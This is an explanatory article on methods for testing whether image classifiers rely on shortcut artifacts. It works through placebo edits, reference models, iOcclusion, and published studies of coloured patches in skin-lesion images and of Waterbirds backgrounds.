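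They then compared training methods that combine two pictures. MixUp blends them, CutMix replaces a rectangle in one picture with the same area of the other, and FMix does this with irregular shapes. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with 30% of each picture covered by pieces of other images. For "random masks", they used FMix with only three fixed shapes, to get a network that tolerates missing content but is still sensitive to unfamiliar edges.

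| Training | Interference index | Accuracy when covered | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.67 | 48.0% | 0.21 |
| MixUp | 0.98 | 58.7% | 0.57 |
| CutMix | 0.14 | 76.6% | 1.09 |
| FMix | 0.15 | 78.0% | 1.46 |
| Random masks | 0.39 | 60.8% | 1.20 |

By accuracy alone, the networks trained with random masks look hardly better than those trained with MixUp. The usual measure thus favours networks whose training resembled the test edit more closely. iOcclusion, the alternative that Marcu and Prügel-Bennett propose, places them between CutMix and FMix. If A_train and A_test are the accuracies on ordinary training and test pictures, and a superscript p marks the accuracies with p% of the pixels covered, then

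iOcclusion = |A_train^p − A_test^p| / |A_train − A_test|.

A network that is robust to missing content should stay accurate on covered training images, which keeps the difference between training and test accuracy large. If the network is fragile, both accuracies fall towards chance and the difference disappears. Suppose training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 95% without covering. If covering lowers them to 80% and 73%, iOcclusion is 1.4, but if it lowers them to 41% and 40%, iOcclusion is 0.2. The researchers rule out ROAR here because it retrains the network, and the question is about the existing one.

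The bias towards similar training is not uniform. With large black rectangles on CIFAR-10, CutMix networks had the highest interference index, 2.20 compared with 1.25 for ordinary training. This may be because CutMix fills its rectangles with pieces of pictures, never with black. But on CIFAR-100 these networks also had the highest index when the rectangles contained pieces of pictures, so this can't be the whole explanation. The index also differed a good deal between architectures with the same training, so reference models should share the deployed model's architecture.

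There was no independent measure of robustness to check iOcclusion against, so the argument that it ranks the random-mask networks correctly assumes that those networks are robust. The ratio also becomes unstable when a network does almost equally well on training and test images, because the denominator is then close to zero. iOcclusion measures tolerance of missing content in general, so it can't replace a placebo in a test for one particular artifact.

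The same bias can affect tests of a correction. One correction in the study by Dembinsky and colleagues trains the network on additional pictures that show only the object. They measure reliance as accuracy on object-only pictures minus accuracy on shortcut-only pictures. This training may therefore improve the score even if the network relies on the shortcut as much as before in complete pictures. Accuracy on complete pictures with random shortcuts also rose, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of reduced reliance. This gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used that same accuracy to choose the strength of the correction.

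Another of their corrections trains the network to make low-confidence predictions when the object is missing. This correction sometimes lowered accuracy on shortcut-only pictures, as a successful correction would, but rarely improved accuracy on complete pictures with random shortcuts. The network may have learned to recognise a missing object while still relying on the shortcut.

Sometimes a correction changes very little. In the X-ray study, 100 further training passes through about 2,200 clean X-rays reduced the difference between the fine-tuned ResNet-50's aligned and reversed scores from 0.999 to 0.980. Clean X-rays contain no symbols, so the network has little opportunity to learn from them that the symbols are uninformative.

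### The skin-lesion example after a correction

In the invented example, the tester measured how coloured and grey patches changed the mean probability of "benign" for 500 malignant lesions. Suppose the developers fine-tune the classifier on pictures with coloured and grey patches pasted equally often onto benign and malignant lesions, then repeat the test on the same 500 lesions.

| | Before | After | Decrease |
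|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Grey patch | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Coloured patch | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Raw gap | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Placebo gap | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Adjusted gap | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The raw gap falls by 0.19. Of this, 0.12 is reduced reliance on the coloured patch, as measured by the adjusted gap. The other 0.07 is greater tolerance of pasted squares, since the score with a meaningless grey patch falls by the same amount. A developer who reported only the raw gap would overstate the reduction in reliance by more than half. Reduced reliance accounts for 63% of the decrease when measured in probability and about 60% in log-odds.

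The remaining adjusted gap of 0.01 is too small to distinguish from zero. If the differences between the two patches still have a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.04.

The split depends on the grey patch remaining a fair placebo. If the developers had fine-tuned only on coloured patches, the classifier would have become used to those but not to grey ones, and the adjusted gap could shrink for that reason alone. The developers can check this by applying the same correction to a balanced reference model. That model had no shortcut to lose, so its raw gap should fall only because it becomes more tolerant of edits, by roughly 0.07 if it started with the same edit sensitivity. Its adjusted gap should stay close to zero.

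Fine-tuning on pasted patches may also teach the classifier to ignore pasted patches while still using real ones. To check, the developers can take photographs with real coloured patches, cover the patch in one copy and an equally large area of plain skin in another, and compare the scores before and after the correction. If covering the real patch still lowers the "benign" score much more than covering the skin after the correction, the classifier still relies on the shortcut.

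## What a prediction gap can be taken to show

A prediction gap shows that an edit changed a model's output. Testers usually also want to conclude that the model uses the artifact as evidence, that it learned to do so in training, or that it will make mistakes because of it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest.

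| Name | What it states | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output claim | The output changes under this edit | A raw gap |
| Content claim | The model responds to the artifact's content | A gap beyond that of a matched placebo |
| Class claim | The model treats the artifact as evidence for a class | A shift towards the class that had the artifact in training |
| Learning claim | The model learned this from the correlation | No such shift in a reference model trained without the correlation |
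| Harm claim | The reliance causes errors in use | Errors on real images that carry the artifact |

A model can respond to an artifact's content without treating it as evidence for the expected class. To support the claim that it does treat it as such evidence, the tester names the class in advance and checks that its score rises. A rise is stronger evidence when there are more classes. If a meaningless disturbance were equally likely to favour any class, it would favour the predicted class 50% of the time with two classes, but only 5% of the time with twenty. Real disturbances often favour particular classes, as when a model labels pictures full of black squares "crossword puzzle", so the tester should also check which class the placebo favours.

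A shift towards the expected class may not come from a correlation in the training data. A round orange sticker may raise the score for "orange" because it looks like an orange, even if no training picture had a sticker. A test for shortcut reliance therefore also has to provide evidence that the model learned the correlation from its training data.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, provide evidence of this kind for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of four equal-sized versions of the dataset, which differed only in the share of birds on the unusual background. They tested each network on the same birds pasted onto both backgrounds. The table gives the accuracies and the drop when the background changes from usual to unusual.

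| Training birds on the unusual background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Drop | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The network trained at 50% is the reference model. The background and the kind of bird are unrelated in its training data, and changing the background hardly affects its accuracy. Without this network, a tester could not rule out that waterbirds are harder to see against land. All four networks trained on pasted birds, so familiarity with pasting can't explain why the drop in accuracy grows as the correlation between background and bird gets stronger.

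Even a learned shortcut may cause few errors in use. Suppose an artifact would change the diagnosis for 70% of malignant lesions but appears beside only 2% of them. The model would then miss 1.4% of all malignant lesions because of the shortcut. To support the harm claim, the tester needs to know how often the artifact occurs in practice and how a real one affects the prediction, since a pasted copy may have a different effect.

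A higher error rate on real images with the artifact does not alone show that a model relies on a shortcut, because those images may be harder for other reasons. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar problem in medical models that perform differently across patient groups, and reports cases in which shortcut learning was not responsible for the difference.

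### Coloured patches in skin-cancer images

The coloured patches in the invented example also appear in real images of skin lesions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from ISIC, a public archive of skin lesions. Elliptical coloured patches, which the researchers describe as colour calibration charts, appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones.

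They trained a VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, on 80% of the images. They kept the feature layers from earlier training on other pictures and adapted only the final layers. The classifier labeled an image "malignant" when its predicted probability for that class was above 0.4.

For the insertion test, the researchers cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into the 492 malignant test images. They discarded the images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361. For the removal test, they used an inpainting network, which fills holes in pictures, to replace the patches in benign test images with generated skin.

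They also replaced the patches in the training images with generated skin and trained a second classifier on the result. The table compares the two classifiers.

| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch pasted into malignant images** | | |
| Average size of the change in probability | 0.462 | 0.206 |
| Images that moved towards "benign" | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Correct before | 88.6% | 83.9% |
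| Correct after | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Images whose diagnosis changed | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| **Patch removed from benign images** | | |
| Average size of the change in probability | 0.268 | 0.044 |
| Images that moved towards "malignant" | 99.7% | 40.4% |
| Images whose diagnosis changed | 21.1% | 0.6% |

Nauta and colleagues describe the 69.5% as a share of the malignant images that the classifier originally got right. But the drop from 88.6% to 19.1% is exactly 69.5 points, so the figure must be a share of all 361 images, or about 251. The classifier originally got about 320 right, and the patches changed its answer for about 78% of those.

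### The 68% figure

Le and colleagues cite this study as showing that a network relying on the patch misses 68% of malignant cases when the patch is absent. The study's results are almost the reverse. The classifier missed 11.4% of the malignant images without a patch and 80.9% with a pasted patch. The study's closest figure to 68% is 69.5%, the share of images whose diagnosis changed when the researchers added a patch.

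The citation therefore reverses the condition and gives a slightly wrong number. The reversal is the more serious error because no malignant image in the archive has a patch. A reader who took the statement literally would expect the classifier to miss most of the archive's malignant lesions, but it detected almost nine out of ten.

Le and colleagues also ran their own insertion test on ISIC images, and the effect was in the expected direction. Their ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant images without patches and 37% of those with a pasted patch. This 20-percentage-point drop is much smaller than the VGG16's, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the network and its training. They did not report a test with a placebo patch, and their result supports the output claim.

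### What the coloured-patch evidence supports

Nauta and colleagues did not paste a neutral patch either. As a control for the insertion test, they filled the area under each pasted patch with generated skin. The scores then stayed much closer to those of the original images, although they show this only in charts. The patches therefore probably didn't lower the scores by covering something important. But generated skin has no sharp border or bright colour, so the control doesn't show how the classifier would react to a grey ellipse. By itself, the 69.5% figure supports only the output claim.

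The removal test has a better control, which also fills areas with generated skin, but in random ellipses on test images that had no patches. Most scores barely changed, and the larger changes tended to be towards "benign". Removing a real patch moved almost every score towards "malignant", by 0.268 on average.

This placebo is an imperfect match for the removal test. It used different images, and some of the ellipses covered part of a lesion or the markings of a ruler. Rulers may be a second artifact because they are more common beside malignant lesions. The placebo also altered the images less, with an average similarity of 0.970, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.899 for the images with patches removed. But to explain the result, these differences would have to reverse the direction of the change as well as enlarge it, so the removal test is fairly good evidence for the content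 claim.

The removal test also supports the class claim, since removing the patch moved the scores away from "benign". The shift towards "benign" after inserting a patch is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93.4% of the retrained classifier's scores also moved that way, even though its training images had no intact patches. Inserting a patch changed the retrained classifier's probabilities 45% as much as the original's, and changed 48% as many diagnoses.

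If the retrained classifier is a fair reference model, nearly half of the insertion effect was not learned from the correlation between patches and benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were off-distribution for the retrained classifier and made its predictions unreliable. That would explain a large change in score but not why almost all the changes went the same way. Both classifiers use the same fixed feature layers, so something in those layers may make a smooth coloured shape look benign.

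The retrained classifier is an imperfect reference, however. It was trained without patches, while the original was trained on about 7,000 images with them, so a patch may disturb the retrained classifier more. Some of its training images may also have contained remnants of patches, from which it could still have learned the shortcut. Either problem would make the comparison underestimate how much the original classifier learned from the correlation. The evidence that the original learned the shortcut is therefore good, but the size of the learned part of the gap is uncertain. A balanced reference model would give a better estimate.

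The study can't support the harm claim because the archive contains no malignant lesion with a real patch. Nauta and colleagues say only that such photographs could appear in future clinical practice, and that the classifier would then be dangerous.

Comparing real photographs with and without patches would not be enough either, because the two groups differ in other ways. The original classifier correctly identified 78.8% of the benign lesions whose patches the researchers had removed, but only 53.7% of the benign lesions that never had one. The researchers suggest that patches may be more common beside clearly benign lesions. Photographing the same malignant lesions with and without a real patch would avoid this problem.

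### Whether unusual inputs are a problem

Some researchers doubt that off-distribution images are a problem for such tests. They argue that a trained classifier is a fixed function that returns an output for any image, so testing it on even a strange image shows what it computes.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the theoretical case for this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They study methods that measure an input's relevance by "dropping" other inputs and averaging the output over possible replacements, and they ask whether the replacements should fit the inputs that remain.

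Their simplest example carries over to horses and source tags. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture shows a horse and x₂ be 1 if it has a tag. Half of the pictures have both and half have neither. The function is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁,

so it ignores the tag. Suppose a tester wants to know how relevant the tag is in a picture that has both. The average output over all pictures is 1/2. If the tester keeps the tag and replaces x₁ only with values that occur together with a tag, x₁ is always 1 and the average rises to 1. The tag gets credit for this rise of 1/2, although the function doesn't use it. The method that Janzing and colleagues examine also considers the case where the tester already knows about the horse, in which the tag adds nothing, and averages the two to get 1/4.

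If the tester instead draws x₁ independently of the tag, the average stays at 1/2 and the tag correctly gets no credit. This requires running the function on a tag without a horse, a combination that never occurs in the data. Janzing and colleagues defend doing so by treating the inputs as causes of the output and leaving aside how horses and tags are related in the world.

The numerical experiments use linear functions, in which each input has the same effect everywhere, so they do not show what happens when a flexible model follows one pattern near its training data and another far from it.

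Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept part of this view in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They work with text classifiers and remove words instead of image regions. For a single trained model, they write, there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", since the tester replaced the words and the output changed. The question of what would have happened if the edited text had been familiar is about a different model.

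Their objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the model has learned from data. Their example is a model that learns whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a marker for a missing word. The marker never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends mostly on the designer's choices and the random numbers used to start training. Suppose the model gives "happy" a positive score of 0.95. If it gives the marker 0.30, the word's importance is the difference, 0.65. Another training run might give the marker 0.80, and the importance would be only 0.15, although both models learned the same thing about "happy".

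Hase and colleagues made such edits familiar to their models by adding a copy of each training text with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but made the models much less sensitive to missing words. In one comparison, removing the words that a random search had picked out as important reduced the models' confidence by 24 points less than it did for ordinary models. As with fine-tuning on edited images, the new training may have changed which words the models rely on. The researchers leave open how much of the difference comes from random starting values.

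*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives more direct evidence that models disagree about unfamiliar inputs. (This Hooker is not the one who proposed ROAR.) The paper criticises a common test for models of tabular data, which shuffles one column among the rows and measures how much the errors increase. For example, shuffling the pregnancy column in a table that also records sex produces rows that describe pregnant men.

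In one simulation, the correct output was x₁ plus a little noise. A second input, x₂, had no effect on the output but was strongly correlated with x₁ (0.9). The researchers trained 100 small neural networks on this data. The networks' outputs varied much more for combinations of x₁ and x₂ far from the training data, and the shuffling test relies on many such combinations.

They also trained random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. Far from the training data, the forests' predictions depended on x₂ as well as x₁. This dependence remained when the predictions were averaged over 100 forests, so it was not an accident of individual training runs. Some trees had split the data by x₂ instead of x₁ because x₂ was nearly as informative in the training data.

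Hooker and Mentch count this as an error because x₂ has no effect on the correct output. But a tester looking for shortcuts would want to find this kind of dependence. The forests used x₂ as a stand-in for x₁ because the two were correlated in training, much as the Fisher vector model used the source tag as a stand-in for a horse.

A shortcut test has to separate features that occurred together in training, or it can't show which of them the model uses. The test images will therefore always be somewhat unfamiliar to the model. The tester can still avoid unfamiliar details that the separation doesn't require, such as a hard border around a pasted tag, or measure their effect with a placebo edit.

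### Which claims the dispute affects

Both sides accept the output claim. If the placebo is well matched, they should also accept the content claim, as long as it describes only how this model responds to these edited images. That limited claim holds even if the model's reaction to a tag's lettering is arbitrary.

The objections start to matter for the class claim, because a model's design or random starting values may push an unfamiliar image towards a class. They matter most for the learning claim, because treating inputs as causes shows what the trained function computes but not why training produced it. A tester who has only the deployed model can't find out why by testing it on more edited images.

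Training several networks from different random starting values shows how much the gap depends on the start. If five networks have adjusted gaps of 0.14, 0.11, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.13, the start has little to do with the result. If the gaps are 0.31, −0.18, 0.06, −0.12 and 0.24, the average is still positive, but the sign of each gap depends on the start. Consistent gaps don't prove that the networks learned the correlation from the data, because the networks may share a bias from their architecture or earlier training. Only a comparison with networks trained without the correlation can rule out that explanation.

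Neither argument settles the harm claim, because harm depends on which images the classifier will receive. If a clinic photographs a malignant lesion beside a coloured patch, that image is off-distribution too, and a wrong diagnosis is just as serious if it results from an accident of training. Someone could also add a sticker to a scene on purpose. A tester concerned with safety should therefore not dismiss a raw gap because the edited image is unusual, unless such images can't occur in practice.

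### When the test finds no gap

A classifier may rely on an artifact and still show no prediction gap because another cue in the image points to the same class. Le and colleagues found an example in their ResNet-18 skin lesion classifier. They pruned the trained network to 80% of its connections, using training data that left out one group of images to choose which connections to keep.

When researchers left benign lesions without patches out of training, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%, but accuracy on benign lesions with patches stayed at 99%. When they left out benign lesions with patches instead, accuracy on those stayed above 90%. They conclude that the network can recognise a benign lesion with a patch from either the patch or the lesion. Removing the patches from such images may therefore change few diagnoses. Testing images in which the two cues disagree, such as malignant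 lesions with patches, is more likely to reveal reliance on the patch.

If two artifacts usually appear together, such as a watermark and a coloured frame, the tester should also remove both at once, because the model can rely on one when the other is missing. Hooker and Mentch likewise recommend removing correlated inputs together when the tester retrains the model.

A score near 0 or 1 can also hide an effect. The retrained skin classifier almost never changed its diagnosis when the researchers removed patches from benign images, and they concluded that it doesn't rely on patches to recognise benign lesions. But it already gave these images a very low probability of "malignant", so a patch could hardly lower that probability further. In malignant images, where the probability had room to fall, the same classifier reacted strongly to pasted patches.

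Another possible reason for the small removal gap is that generated skin may itself have become a weak sign of "benign", because the retrained classifier learned from thousands of benign images with generated skin and no malignant ones. Filling random areas with generated skin lowered the retrained classifier's detection rate for malignant lesions by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for the original. Nauta and colleagues considered this explanation and found no strong bias. Still, if generated skin pushes the score in the same direction as the patch did, replacing the patch with generated skin will change the score little.

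An edit can fail because the pasted tag is too small, too blurred or the wrong colour for the classifier to recognise. The tester can check for this by removing a real tag and pasting it back, as with the ruler in the mole photo. If the horse score falls and doesn't recover, the classifier probably doesn't recognise pasted tags.

Removal can fail in a similar way. Nauta and colleagues noticed that some of their masks did not cover the whole patch. The program that filled the hole might then have extended the patch's remaining colour into it, restoring the patch instead of removing it, so they enlarged the masks.

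A weak edit may also fall below the strength at which the model reacts. Hooker and Mentch point out that a model's output can be almost flat around all the observed data and change sharply further away. A classifier might ignore a faint watermark but react strongly to a slightly darker one. Testing several strengths, up to the strongest that occurs in real images, guards against this.

Finally, the test may have too few images. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, a test on 25 images has a standard error of 0.06 and a 95% interval of about 0.12 either side of the mean, so a measured mean gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 0.10. A null result is informative if the interval excludes any gap large enough to matter and the same test detects reliance in a reference model known to use the artifact.

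### What to report

A report of an insertion or removal test should state the following:

- The edit: where the artifact came from, where and how the tester pasted or removed it, and which images the tester excluded. Nauta and colleagues excluded 131 of their 492 malignant images by hand, but also checked that including them made no significant difference.
- The placebo: what it kept and what it left out, with its own gap reported separately. If there was no placebo, the report should say so.
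- The scale: probability, log-odds or changed labels. For changed labels, the report should give the threshold and how the tester chose it. In the coloured-patch study, the researchers chose 0.4 after looking at the predicted probabilities, partly to detect more cancers. A different threshold would have given a different number of changed diagnoses.
- The interval: its width and which sources of uncertainty it includes. The 69.5% in the coloured-patch study has no interval. With 361 images, a simple calculation gives about 65% to 74%, which covers the choice of lesions but not differences between training runs.
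- The direction: which class the tester expected to gain, and what share of the images moved towards it. An average of absolute changes doesn't contain this information.
- The claim: the strongest one that the evidence supports, in words that don't suggest a stronger one. "Pasting a coloured patch beside a malignant lesion usually changes this classifier's diagnosis to benign" is an output claim. "The classifier misses cancers because of coloured patches" is a harm claim, and needs photographs of malignant lesions with real patches.
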